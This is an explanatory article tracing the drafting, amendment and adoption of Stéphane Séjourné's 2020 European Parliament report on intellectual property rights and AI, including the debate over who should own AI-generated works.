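# How Stéphane Séjourné's 2020 European Parliament report on AI and intellectual property was drafted and adopted

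## The procedure, the rapporteur and the April 2020 draft

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies. It deals with the rights that companies and researchers can hold over AI systems, and with the rights, if any, that someone should hold over what those systems produce. The European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), a summary of the adopted text, gives the result as 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of the liberal Renew Europe group who later became France's foreign minister, wrote the original draft. Before the vote, members replaced his most far-reaching proposal, a recommendation that copyright in certain AI-generated works should go to whoever lawfully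 prepared and published them.

### How an own-initiative report works

Séjourné's report was an own-initiative report, marked INI in its file number, 2020/2015(INI). In ordinary EU lawmaking, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt it. An own-initiative report starts without a Commission proposal. A committee chooses a subject, gets permission to write about it and sends the full Parliament a motion for a resolution. If the motion passes, Parliament has stated a position and made requests that the Commission may ignore and no court can enforce.

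Permission for an own-initiative report comes from the Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups. For example, the European Parliament's *Decisions concerning certain documents* (2017) shows that the Conference approved a batch of these reports on 9 March 2017 and that the plenary minutes listed them a week later. The procedure then came under Rule 52 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure. By 2020 it was Rule 54, which Parltrack, an independent website that collects Parliament's records, gives as the legal basis for Séjourné's file. A draft report on copyright and generative AI from the European Parliament (2025) cites Rule 55.

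Little normally follows adoption except a written reply from the Commission. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) had another own-initiative report on AI in the same period, by Gilles Lebreton, on international law and military uses. According to the European Parliament's procedure file for that report, *Artificial intelligence*, the plenary voted on 20 January 2021, the procedure in Parliament ended the next day, and the Commission responded on 9 July.

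JURI was responsible for Séjourné's report because its remit includes intellectual property. A rapporteur writes the first draft, negotiates changes with shadow rapporteurs from the other political groups, and then defends the result in committee and in plenary. The April 2020 draft was therefore Séjourné's own text, and JURI had not yet voted on it.

### How Séjourné came to hold the file

Committees allocate reports among the political groups through a points system. Each group receives points according to its size and uses them to bid for the reports it wants. The groups' coordinators in the committee negotiate the allocation.

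The exact date of his appointment is uncertain; Parltrack lists him as rapporteur but gives no date. The nearest evidence comes from Lebreton's file, whose number is only two lower. Parliament announced that file's referral to JURI on 16 January 2020, and JURI appointed Lebreton on 27 January. By mid-February, three JURI members were already working on a package covering liability, ethics and intellectual property, according to *AI*, a note from the digital security industry association Eurosmart. An appointment in January or early February would fit this evidence, though it could have come a little earlier, since the transport committee chose its own rapporteur on Lebreton's file a day before Parliament announced the referral.

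The other two rapporteurs in the package were Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, who covered the ethics of AI, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, who covered civil liability for harm caused by AI systems. Their reports had more legal weight than Séjourné's. Both were legislative own-initiative reports (INL), as Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* pointed out. Through such a report, Parliament formally asks the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission has to give reasons if it declines. García del Blanco's text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), accordingly cites Rule 47 and has an annex with detailed recommendations for the proposal Parliament wanted.

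Séjourné's report had no such annex. He could recommend a rule on who owns AI output only in a paragraph of a resolution, which would not have given anyone a copyright even if Parliament had adopted it unanimously. He also worked on the ethics file. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists him as a shadow rapporteur, with 142 amendments.

The Commission published its White Paper on AI and a European Data Strategy on 19 February 2020. The three members had already begun work, but Séjourné's draft came two months later. The Commission wanted to open a public consultation and perhaps propose laws by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's May news report *Idea of a European Artificial Intelligence Agency is controversial in European Parliament*. Parliament's committees had some trouble dividing the subject among themselves, and about a dozen substantive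 reports were in preparation.

In his first paragraph, Séjourné welcomed both Commission documents but wrote that the Commission did not seem to have addressed the protection of intellectual property in the development of AI, despite its importance to the EU economy. That complaint was a little too broad. In paragraph 15 of the same draft, he noted that the Commission was considering an evaluation of the intellectual property framework as part of its work on data, with a possible revision of the Database Directive and a possible clarification of the rules on trade secrets. The Commission had not yet addressed AI output, but it published a study of that question late in 2020. *AI and EU Intellectual Property Policy* (2020), a law-blog post, quotes from the study, in which Christian Hartmann, Jacqueline Allan and three co-authors examined copyright and patent protection for "AI-assisted outputs".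 They used that phrase for things made by AI as well as things made with its help, two categories that the members working on Séjourné's report later separated.

### The patent and copyright rules behind the draft

The European Patent Office grants patents under a treaty called the European Patent Convention. Article 52 lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods and computer programs, but Article 52(3) excludes them only "as such". An inventor therefore cannot patent a learning algorithm in the abstract, but can patent a heart monitor that uses a neural network to detect irregular beats, because the network serves a technical purpose. The invention must also be new, involve an inventive step (not be obvious to a skilled person) and be capable of industrial application, and the applicant must describe it fully enough for others to carry it out.

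Copyright requires originality, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Cofemel* in September 2019 that a work is original if it reflects its author's personality, as an expression of free and creative choices. The code of an AI system can meet that test like any other program. The system's output is harder to protect, because a picture or melody that a machine produces without human choices has no author whose personality it could reflect.

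### The draft's case on patents, legal personality and data

JURI published Séjourné's draft, document PE650.527, on 24 April 2020, according to the law firm CMS's note *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*. *AI and IP frameworks in the EU* (2020), a law-blog post, reproduces the draft in full. It has 12 recitals (A to L), 17 numbered paragraphs and an explanatory statement of Séjourné's reasoning. Members amend and vote on the recitals and paragraphs, while the explanatory statement remains the rapporteur's own.

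CMS found the draft's general tone favourable to intellectual property rights in AI, and the recitals support that reading. Séjourné linked these rights to the aim of making the EU the world leader in AI and to its "digital and industrial sovereignty". He argued that legal certainty brings investment, and that the EU should regulate as one bloc because this would avoid fragmenting the single market and its rules might become an international benchmark. In paragraph 16 he asked the Commission to seek the highest level of protection for European AI developers in international talks, in particular at the World Intellectual Property Organization.

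Within the EU, he mostly asked for further study. Paragraph 5 recommends an assessment by sector and by type of right that would consider the degree of human intervention, the role of the data and the economic balance of each sector. Paragraph 6 lists the fields to examine, from patents and trade marks to databases and trade secrets, and adds the question of whether contract law and competition rules need strengthening.

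The explanatory statement divides the subject into an upstream part, about protecting AI technology itself, and a downstream part, about what the technology creates. Séjourné saw no need for new patent law to protect the technology itself. Recitals H to J treat AI as mathematical methods and computer programs, which are unpatentable as such. Under paragraph 7, however, if a claim concerns a device, or a method that involves technical means, its purpose taken as a whole is technical and the exclusion does not apply. AI innovations are therefore patentable when they meet the usual criteria. Séjourné thought it crucial that European start-ups know this.

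To show how much was at stake, he cited European Patent Office figures for "core AI technologies", meaning inventions directly related to the operation of AI. Applications rose from 396 in 2010 to 1,264 in 2017. He described this as more than a tripling in a decade, but the rise took only seven years. He added that applicants were filing more in some countries outside the EU.

His doubts about patents concerned disclosure. Patent law requires a comprehensive description of the technology, and Séjourné warned in paragraph 8 that the complexity of an AI system's reasoning may make this difficult. A company can keep its system secret instead, but trade secret law permits reverse engineering, which he also flagged as a possible problem. The paragraph's list of basic conditions for a patent includes the same condition twice, as "not self-evident" and as involving an inventive step, and omits industrial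 application. Séjourné accepted that AI helps patent offices search earlier inventions, but wanted the granting of rights to remain based on review by a human examiner. Paragraph 12 extends this to decisions on who is liable for infringement.

In paragraph 9, on the downstream part, Séjourné wrote that questions arise about who owns the rights as the creative process becomes more autonomous, and that it would not be appropriate to give AI legal personality. Parliament had been less definite in February 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Séjourné argued that people still program the systems, select the input data and apply the results, and that a self-conscious AI was a very futuristic prospect. Since he had ruled out AI as an owner, he had to find a human owner or accept that nobody would own the output.

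The draft favours wider access to data but also raises the question of protecting it. Recital L describes AI as heavily dependent on data and wider access to databases as crucial for European development. In the explanatory statement, Séjourné worried about lock-in, the dominance of certain companies and data that does not circulate. For the short term, he suggested licensing agreements for industrial data and national laws to carry out the Open Data Directive, which covers public sector information. For the longer term, he looked to a forthcoming Commission proposal on common European data areas, which he considered decisive for sensitive material such as health databases. In paragraph 14, however, he asked whether EU intellectual property rules could protect the data that AI needs, and called for comprehensive information on the use of protected data, particularly between platforms and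 businesses. The draft contains no rule for cases where access and protection conflict.

The draft deals only briefly with copyrighted training material. Paragraph 13 refers the matter to the text and data mining exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The broader exception lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for automated analysis, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightholders have expressly reserved that use. Member states had until June 2021 to write the directive into national law, so in April 2020 there was little evidence of how it worked in practice. The paragraph also mentions deepfakes made from copyrighted material as a possible source of infringement.

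### Paragraph 10: who owns what an AI generates

Paragraph 10 is one long sentence in three steps.

In the first, Séjourné wanted Parliament to consider protecting what AI creates, both technical and artistic, to encourage more of it. This is the usual economic case for intellectual property, applied to machine output. The usual objection is that a right encourages only people who would otherwise not have bothered, and Séjourné offered no evidence that AI output was in short supply. Although he mentioned technical creations, the rest of the paragraph concerns copyright and doesn't address who might patent an invention that an AI system came up with.

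Séjourné then argued that "certain works" by AI can count as "equivalent to intellectual works", so that copyright could cover them. His argument depends most on this claim, because under the *Cofemel* test a work made without human creative choices is not original. He avoided the test, without changing it, by calling these works "equivalent". He gave no criterion for deciding which works qualify.

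In the same paragraph, Séjourné recommended assigning the rights to "the person who prepares and publishes a work lawfully", unless the technology's designer has expressly reserved the right to use the work in that way. Suppose a small studio uses a composition program to generate a jingle and releases it. The studio would own the copyright by default, but the software company could prevent this with a reservation, presumably in its licence terms. The musicians whose recordings were used to train the program would have no share in the jingle, and their only means of control would be the separate reservation under the text and data mining rules.

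The wording leaves several cases open. If the software company does make a reservation, it is unclear whether the company then owns the jingle or nobody does. The publication condition is also odd, because ordinary copyright exists from the moment of creation. A novelist owns the copyright in an unpublished manuscript, but it is unclear what rights the studio has before release. The word "prepares" could mean designing the whole project or just pressing a button.

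Séjourné defended the idea in the explanatory statement, beginning with originality. He conceded that the originality requirement could be an obstacle for AI-generated creations, but saw a general trend towards "an objective concept of relative novelty", under which a work need only differ from existing ones. If that were the law, the author's personality would no longer matter and a machine's work could qualify. However, he cited no judgment in support, and *Cofemel*, decided seven months earlier, is evidence against such a trend.

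He also argued that AI-generated and traditional creation both expand cultural heritage, even if the act of creation differs, and that opinion seemed to be moving towards accepting something as a work of art for "the creative result rather than the creative process". His example was the "Next Rembrandt", a painting in Rembrandt's style that a computer generated after 346 of the artist's works were digitised. The example is weaker than it looks, because a team of data scientists, engineers and art historians produced the picture in 2016 and plenty of human choice went into it. It could equally be called an AI-assisted work that needs no new rule. Séjourné acknowledged in recital K that AI-assisted and AI-generated creation are sometimes difficult to tell apart.

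Séjourné also had a more practical worry about performers. A singer who records a song has her own rights in the performance, which lawyers call related rights. Séjourné held that these rights presuppose copyright in the song, so leaving AI-generated songs unprotected could leave their singers without rights too. This overstates the link, because a pianist who records Bach has rights in the recording even though Bach's music is out of copyright. The real difficulty is narrower. International law defines performers as people who perform literary or artistic works, and one might deny that an AI-generated song is a "work" in that sense.

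He compared the designer's veto to the 2019 directive's exception for text and data mining. The directive lets developers use works as training data unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Paragraph 10 would similarly let users own the output unless the designer had reserved it. But the directive's exception loosens an existing exclusive right, while paragraph 10 would create a new one and give the opt-out to a software company instead of to authors.

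Séjourné also asked for more in the paragraph than in the statement. In the statement he proposed only an assessment of "the advisability of granting copyright" to the natural person who prepares and publishes the work. In paragraph 10 he recommended assigning the rights without a prior assessment, although he had asked for an assessment covering copyright in paragraphs 5 and 6. He also replaced "natural person" with "person", which could include a company. Only the paragraph would go to a vote, and JURI's members first discussed the draft, with this stronger wording, on 12 May.

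## The shadow rapporteurs, the amendments and the three committee opinions

JURI discussed Séjourné's draft only briefly on 12 May 2020, when it had three AI drafts on its agenda. Agence Europe reported in detail on the arguments about the other two, over a proposed EU agency for AI and conflicting definitions of risky systems, but mentioned only "a quick discussion" of intellectual property. Members set out their objections in written amendments about two weeks later.

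Each of the other political groups had a shadow rapporteur for the report. Parltrack lists Andrzej Halicki for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Tiemo Wölken for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Patrick Breyer for the Greens/EFA, Luisa Regimenti for the right-wing Identity and Democracy group (ID), Angel Dzhambazki for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Emmanuel Maurel for the Left (GUE/NGL).

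Breyer, of the German Pirate Party, tabled 28 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)*, and sought weaker intellectual property rights almost throughout. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2020/2015(INI)* lists 15 amendments by Dzhambazki, many of which replace "AI" with "AI and related technologies" or add references to defence and industrial capacity. Maurel tabled eight. In amendment 69, he asked that companies developing AI with public money offer easier access and an affordable price in return.

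Members who were not shadow rapporteurs could also table amendments. Axel Voss, who was writing the liability report, tabled 23, which appear in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2015(INI)*.

### Counting the amendments

Committee members tabled 312 amendments in all. JURI's members tabled 142, collected in document PE652.449 of 27 May. Members of three other committees tabled the remaining 170 on their own committees' draft opinions: 70 in culture (CULT), 53 in transport (TRAN) and 47 in internal market (IMCO).

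Parltrack counts each numbered amendment once in that total. Adding up the members' individual totals would give too high a figure, because members can sign an amendment together. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2015(INI)* and *8 Amendments of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2015(INI)* list the same seven JURI amendments for two Socialists, Kaili of Greece and Gebhardt of Germany. Gebhardt's eighth was in IMCO. Each committee numbers its amendments from 1, so the file contains four unrelated amendments numbered 44.

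### Nine attempts to change paragraph 10

Members tabled nine amendments to paragraph 10, more than to any other paragraph. In it, Séjourné recommended giving the rights in AI-generated works to whoever lawfully prepared and published them.

Two members proposed deleting the ownership rule: Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, in amendment 98 (Parltrack, *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*), and József Szájer, a Hungarian member of the EPP group, in amendment 99. Szájer also proposed a new paragraph, amendment 108, suggesting an assessment of whether some AI-generated works might qualify for copyright and, if so, who might own it (Parltrack, *3 Amendments of József SZÁJER related to 2020/2015(INI)*). This was close to what Séjourné had proposed in his explanatory statement. Gunnar Beck, a German member of ID, made a similar proposal in amendment 105, which replaced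 the ownership rule with a request that the copyright question "be carefully assessed" (Parltrack, *9 Amendments of Gunnar BECK related to 2020/2015(INI)*).

Breyer went further in amendment 101 and proposed ruling the copyright out. He argued that in continental Europe an "intellectual creation" is tied to its author's personality, so only natural persons can be authors and information produced by AI should not be eligible for copyright. Séjourné had tried to get round this originality test. Breyer also argued that authors already earn little and that a new class of protected machine works would compete with them. Copyright would give companies more reason to produce AI music, for example, which was Séjourné's stated aim. Breyer's economic argument is still open to doubt, because unprotected AI music would also compete with musicians and might be cheaper, since nobody could charge a licence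 fee for it.

Other members kept the ownership rule and adjusted it. In amendment 102, Kaili and Gebhardt proposed requiring permission from copyright holders when AI-generated content is "derivative" of their protected material, unless an exception applies. A studio that generated a jingle with a program trained on commercial recordings might need the consent of the recordings' owners. It is hard to tell how often this would happen, because the amendment doesn't define "derivative" and the existing exceptions for text and data mining already allow a good deal of copying for training.

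In amendment 104, Voss filled the draft's gap on AI-generated inventions by extending the paragraph to inventions and patents. He also made explicit that a company could own the rights. But the ownership test doesn't suit patents. Under European patent law, publishing an invention before filing normally destroys its novelty, so a company that "prepares and publishes" its AI-generated invention first would usually be unable to patent it.

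Maurel's amendment 106 appears to remove the technology designer's right to reserve the use of the work. Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2015(INI)* runs the old and new wording together, but the combined list shows the paragraph unchanged as far as the word "lawfully", just before the reservation begins. Without the reservation, the studio would own its jingle whatever the software company's licence terms said.

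Amendment 110, whose author is uncertain, is a new paragraph advising caution about protecting works that AI generates "autonomously and entirely", on the grounds that protection could undermine the principle of originality and put machine output in direct competition with human authors. It leaves room for protecting work that a person makes with AI's help.

Members of the same political group proposed conflicting amendments. Voss and Szájer both sat with the EPP, but one wanted to widen the paragraph and the other wanted to delete it. Among the Socialists, Benifei proposed deleting it, while Kaili and Gebhardt proposed adding a condition. Judging by these amendments, the two largest groups in Parliament had not settled on a position by the end of May.

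### Where assisted work ends and generated work begins

The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the amendments, found the distinction between human and AI-generated works particularly controversial. Séjourné's recital K had noted only the difficulty of distinguishing AI-assisted from AI-generated creation. In amendment 40, Voss rewrote it to stress the importance of doing so. He argued in amendment 97 that only AI-generated creations raise new regulatory problems, particularly about ownership and who counts as the inventor. If a composer uses software to clean up a melody, existing copyright law can deal with the result.

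In amendment 96, Benifei made a different distinction, between rights over AI technology and rights over the content it generates. He did not want a strong case for protecting a company's software to justify protecting everything the software produces. He warned that AI creations could harm human creators by distorting prices and pay, and could concentrate the market in favour of the AI's owners.

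Neither amendment contains a test for classifying a particular work. Voss came closest in amendment 78, which listed the AI's autonomy as a factor to assess alongside the degree of human intervention, which was already in the draft. Breyer made classification harder in amendment 38, a recital stating that the self-learning abilities of AI always involve some human intervention. If so, works differ in the degree of intervention, and classifying them requires deciding how much is enough.

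### Access to code and the protection of trade secrets

In amendment 73, Breyer also argued that the authorities would need access to code and data to enforce the EU's planned rules on trustworthy AI. He wanted the public to have access as well for some high-risk systems, such as those that government bodies use on citizens, and argued that intellectual property rights should not prevent this.

Daniel Buda, a Romanian EPP member, addressed the same conflict in amendment 74 (Parltrack, *9 Amendments of Daniel BUDA related to 2020/2015(INI)*). He asked for intellectual property rules to be consistent with requirements for algorithmic transparency and, "at the same time", with the protection of trade secrets. These aims can conflict, for example when a welfare office uses a private company's program to flag possible fraud and a claimant asks to see how it works. Breyer's text supports disclosure,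 while Buda's supports both the claimant and the company and so doesn't resolve the dispute.

Amendment 142, whose author is again uncertain, takes a third approach. It would have Parliament declare that intellectual property regimes should not be used to limit the transparency of AI decisions, weaken control by supervisory bodies, get round open-source requirements in public tenders or prevent digital services from connecting with each other. Unlike Breyer's amendment, it would not give anyone a right to see the code.

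The same disagreement arose over paragraph 8, where Séjourné had described reverse engineering, taking a product apart to learn how it works, as a possible problem for AI developers. Voss called the legal exception that permits it "controversial" (amendment 93). Breyer proposed describing it as of core importance for innovation and research (amendment 92).

### Training data and the Database Directive

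In amendment 133, Breyer called for fewer barriers to text and data mining and more flexible use of protected material. He argued that developers who fear infringement claims tend to train their systems on public domain or freely licensed material, because it is easy to get and legally safe. This skews the selection of data, he said, and can lead to more harmful bias in the results.

The first part of this is plausible, since a system trained on books old enough to be out of copyright will pick up the attitudes of their period. But Breyer also called the greatest possible quantity of non-personal data "the most efficient way" of reducing bias, which is doubtful because a larger collection can have the same gaps as a smaller one. Rightholders can sometimes reserve their works from mining in ways that a machine cannot read, and in amendment 134 he wanted the Commission to issue guidance on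 making such reservations publicly available in one central place.

Voss took nearly the opposite view in amendment 123. He argued that existing copyright law was fit for purpose, so training on protected works needed no new policy or exceptions, and companies should use licensing agreements. Kaili and Gebhardt were more concerned with finding out what developers had used. In amendment 119, they favoured legally requiring developers, deployers or users to keep an auditable record of data throughout a system's life, which would help a musician prove that a program had drawn on her recordings.

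In amendment 85, Breyer asked the Commission to repeal the 1996 Database Directive. The directive gives the maker of a database a special right, the *sui generis* right, if collecting or presenting its contents took substantial investment, even when their selection is not original. Breyer cited the Commission's December 2005 evaluation to claim that this right had caused a fall in European database production. The evaluation recorded a fall but described the right's economic effect as unproven. In amendment 136, Benifei instead welcomed a possible revision of the directive, which the Commission was already considering.

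### Why Séjourné amended his own draft

Members would vote on the text JURI had published in April, so Séjourné, like everyone else, had to table amendments to change it. He tabled six, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2015(INI)*.

Two amendments corrected Séjourné's account of patent law. In recital J, he had treated Article 52(3) of the European Patent Convention as a special route to patenting software, although it only narrows the exclusion of programs and mathematical methods. In amendment 35, he reworded the recital to say that patents may protect AI technologies unless the claim is for a program or mathematical method as such. Amendment 87 corrected a related mistake in paragraph 7, which had suggested that a mathematical method could itself become a technical invention. The new wording describes the method as used for a technical purpose within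 an invention.

Voss proposed similar corrections. Breyer's amendment 29, by contrast, would have had Parliament state that AI technologies are mathematical methods and "therefore not subject to patent protection", which is not how the European Patent Office applies the convention. Slaughter and May also noted suggestions to lower the threshold for patents on AI inventions in socially beneficial fields such as healthcare, the environment and education.

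Séjourné's other changes were about policy. In amendment 17 he called for strong safeguards against abuse of the patent system, and in amendment 141 he identified the abusers as patent assertion entities, firms that sell no products themselves and buy patents in order to sue companies that do. A small AI developer may pay a high settlement even if it has a good defence, because fighting the case would cost more. Séjourné asked the Commission to review its guidance on enforcing patents and other rights in light of such practices. In amendment 16 he called in general terms for an effective intellectual property system that helps innovators bring products to market, and in amendment 1 he added a reference to the EU institutions' agreement on better law-making.

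Liesje Schreinemacher, a Dutch colleague in Renew Europe, evidently signed these four with him, since Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Liesje SCHREINEMACHER related to 2020/2015(INI)* lists them too, but not the two legal corrections. None of Séjourné's six amendments concerned paragraph 10, which he may have expected to settle in negotiations with the shadow rapporteurs.

### What the other three committees wanted

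Opinion committees send suggestions, which the responsible committee can accept or reject. Each of the three had its own rapporteur, who wrote a draft opinion for colleagues to amend.

Parltrack dates the culture committee's amendments to 8 April, more than two weeks before JURI published Séjourné's draft, so the committee's members were not reacting to his ownership rule. Their rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Sabine Verheyen, had raised the subject independently, writing that AI systems can create cultural works with minimal human input. She proposed assessing whether the human creator was still an adequate basis for intellectual property in such works, and doubted that copyright should go automatically to the owner of the software. She also worried that a legal vacuum would leave the cultural industries vulnerable to AI-generated works, and wanted clarity on who is liable when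 an AI system infringes copyright.

Verheyen then proposed two additions to her own draft, which appear in Parltrack's *Activities of Sabine VERHEYEN related to 2020/2015(INI)*. In one, she recalled that data mining requires lawful access and that rightholders can opt out. In the other, she stated that existing copyright law still applies when an author uses AI only as a tool. Voss later made the same distinction in JURI.

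Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate and the Greens' shadow rapporteur in CULT, wanted to delete her paragraph on the human creator. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2015(INI)* also contains early versions of Breyer's amendments on data mining and on repealing the Database Directive, some in nearly the same words. Breyer, also a Pirate, tabled his in JURI seven weeks later as part of the same campaign.

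In IMCO, the Polish conservative Adam Bielan wrote a draft opinion that focused on businesses. It called for equally effective protection for all companies and for help to start-ups and smaller firms through EU programmes. Bielan wanted any regulation of AI to protect trade secrets, particularly where it set detailed requirements for high-risk applications. He was sceptical of disclosure as a safeguard because some systems adjust themselves after every input, so a description made in advance may no longer match the system in use. He wanted certified applications to be transparent and explainable, but argued that publishing the code would not necessarily achieve this. In response, members proposed measures including protection for whistleblowers and exceptions to intellectual property rights in emergencies such as the pandemic.

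The transport rapporteur, Andor Deli of Hungary, saw fragmented intellectual property law as an obstacle to AI in transport. He asked the Commission to evaluate the rules, propose legislation where necessary and consider whether companies should be able to patent software or algorithms. He feared that the sector's heavy patenting could lead to mass litigation. He also addressed standard essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to comply with a technical standard such as 5G. Their owners could block competitors, so Deli recalled the principle that owners should license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. On data, he supported a common European space for mobility data and better access for small firms.

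Deli amended his own draft even more than Séjourné amended his. Parltrack's *Activities of Andor DELI related to 2020/2015(INI)* lists ten changes, including references to legal certainty, 5G networks and patents that could improve road safety. A sentence from another TRAN amendment, on tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic, later reached the plenary. Parltrack's *Activities of Anne-Sophie PELLETIER related to 2020/2015(INI)* dates the IMCO opinion to 8 July and the TRAN opinion to 13 July.

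### What the trademark lobby obtained

The International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents brand owners, announced after the plenary vote that Parliament had included provisions it sought. INTA's *IP Rights and AI* (2020) describes its Europe office as very active in shaping the report and claims success in obtaining human review where AI has legal consequences, both in the registration of intellectual property rights and in their enforcement.

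Séjourné's April draft already contained part of this in paragraph 12, on human verification, so the amendments are not evidence that INTA introduced that principle.

The amendments support a narrower version of the claim. Voss's amendment 115 added that people should review registration procedures case by case, "to ensure the quality and fairness of decisions", and INTA quotes almost the same words from the adopted report. INTA also quotes a sentence on enforcement from paragraph 6 that matches amendment 80 word for word, though it is uncertain who wrote that amendment. Voss's amendment 120 also called for human intervention when enforcement has legal consequences, and for the use of AI to assist "brand owners and practitioners", whom INTA represents. INTA did not publish the wording it had submitted or name a member who tabled it. Its requests and the amendments clearly agree, but Voss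 could have reached the same position independently.

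## The compromise text and the Legal Affairs Committee vote

By late September 2020 the political groups' negotiators had turned 142 JURI amendments and three committee opinions into a single text. They used compromise amendments, each of which replaces several competing ones. If a committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces fall without a vote. JURI voted on the compromises for Séjourné's report on Monday 28 September, according to Agence Europe's preview of the final vote. The European Parliament's press release from later that week, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, confirms that members approved all of them.

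In the final committee vote on Thursday 1 October, JURI adopted Séjourné's report by 19 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The same day, it adopted two other reports with no votes against: Voss's on liability, by 23 votes with 1 abstention, and García del Blanco's on ethics, by 20 votes with 4 abstentions. JURI tabled Séjourné's report for plenary the next day as A9-0176/2020. The tabled report records how each member voted, while Parliament's press release gives only the totals.

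### What Séjourné and his group said

In Renew Europe's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Séjourné said that the vote sent "a clear signal" to the Commission that the European framework for intellectual property "is not adapted to tomorrow's technologies". He wanted to make it easier both to protect and to circulate copyrighted content, patents and data, which he considered essential to the European Data Strategy. According to Agence Europe, he told a press conference that Europe was at a crossroads and that the Commission should establish an ethical and responsible model of AI that Europe could export to the rest of the world.

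His group also said that, according to the report, current law was adequate for works that people make with AI's help, while works that AI generates autonomously "should be eligible for protection". The claim about autonomous works is hard to reconcile with the text JURI had just adopted.

### How paragraph 10 changed

Paragraph 15 of the resolution that plenary adopted on 20 October replaced paragraph 10 of the April draft, which contained an ownership rule for AI-generated works. Plenary seems to have left paragraph 15 as JURI wrote it, since Parltrack lists separate votes only on paragraphs 9 and 18 of the committee report. The paragraph's main statements also appear in two descriptions of the committee report, a summary by the policy-tracking website Digital Watch, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopts reports on AI* (2020), and a commentary by the Spanish law firm Garrigues,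 *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2020).

In translation from the Dutch version of the resolution, the European Parliament's *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020), the changes were these:

| | April draft, paragraph 10 | Adopted text, paragraph 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical creations by AI | Parliament should consider protecting them | Intellectual property law must protect them |
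| Artistic works by AI | Certain works could have copyright | Works produced autonomously might not qualify for copyright |
| Owner | Whoever lawfully prepares and publishes the work | Only a natural or legal person who lawfully created the work, if there are any rights |
| Designer of the technology | May reserve the use | No power to reserve it |
| Protected material used | No condition | Copyright holder's permission, unless an exception or limitation applies |
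| Request to the Commission | None | Support common EU copyright rules, if such works can qualify |

Members strengthened the part on technical creations, saying this would encourage investment and improve legal certainty, but they did not explain how the protection would work. According to Parliament's press release, members had specified that only humans could be inventors, but the adopted text contains no such rule and lists inventorship among the unresolved questions. In January 2020, the European Patent Office had published its reasons for refusing two applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. It held that an inventor must be a human being.

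If a company's program designed a new catalyst and no person contributed enough to count as its inventor, the company would have nobody to name on a patent application, even though Parliament wanted the law to protect such inventions. The company could legally protect the formula as a trade secret. But secrecy would not spread the invention, and in paragraph 11 members praised patents partly for spreading inventions.

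On artistic works, members adopted Breyer's reasoning that originality relates to a natural person and that the concept of an "intellectual creation" relates to the author's personality. But they softened his conclusion that AI output should not be eligible for copyright, writing in the compromise that it "might not" be eligible. Their request to the Commission for a "horizontal" and technologically neutral approach allows for the possibility that it is. That request came from Verheyen's draft opinion for the culture committee.

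The ownership sentence combines proposals from several members. Voss wanted to include companies and restrict who could own the rights, Maurel apparently wanted to remove the designer's veto, and Kaili and Gebhardt wanted permission from copyright holders. In the Dutch translation, rights should be *transferable* only to people or companies that created the work, which would be a rule about sales. But the Romanian version, the European Parliament's *Drepturile de proprietate intelectuală pentru dezvoltarea tehnologiilor din domeniul inteligenței artificiale* (2020), uses "assigned" in the sense of allocated. Members more likely meant this, because it fits both the draft and Voss's amendment.

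The new sentence removes the draft's odd condition that the owner must publish the work, but it has its own problem. If an AI system produced a studio's jingle autonomously, no person created it, so nobody meets the condition for owning it. The sentence gives the studio rights only if "created" includes setting the system to work, and members didn't say whether it does.

The permission requirement is also difficult to apply. Kaili and Gebhardt had limited it to AI output "derivative" of protected material, but the compromise covers protected material that someone has used. The studio may not know which recordings the software company used for training. If the company relied on the text and data mining exception, the studio needs no permission. If the musicians had reserved their recordings from mining, that reservation could apparently prevent the studio from owning the jingle. This would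 give the musicians some control over the output, which Séjourné's draft had not given them.

### The distinction between assisted and generated works

In paragraph 13, members kept Séjourné's refusal to give AI legal personality and added the reason, taken from amendment 94, that doing so would weaken incentives for human creators. They also limited his remark about uncertain ownership to artistic content.

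Paragraph 14 adopts Voss's distinction, from amendment 97, between AI-generated creations, which raise new regulatory problems, and an author's use of AI only as a tool, where existing law still applies. Verheyen had made the point about existing law in the culture committee. Members added fair remuneration and market concentration to Voss's list of problems, which reflects Benifei's concerns in amendment 96. They also accepted an amendment, which Parltrack lists under Voss's name, that separates rights over AI technology from rights over its output. However, they omitted Voss's statement that intellectual property rights protect human-generated work, which would have been difficult to reconcile with a demand to protect technical creations by AI.

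Séjourné had written in the recitals that AI-assisted and AI-generated creations are sometimes difficult to tell apart. Members replaced this with a statement that it is important to distinguish them, but the resolution contains no test for deciding doubtful cases.

### Other amendments that survived

The text grew from 17 paragraphs to 23, partly because JURI added passages from the other committees on topics such as transport data, 5G networks and the algorithms of streaming services. JURI kept Amendment 59 almost word for word in paragraph 3, which calls for common AI rules in the form of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, instead of a directive, which each country has to write into national law. This provision covers AI law as a whole, well beyond intellectual property.

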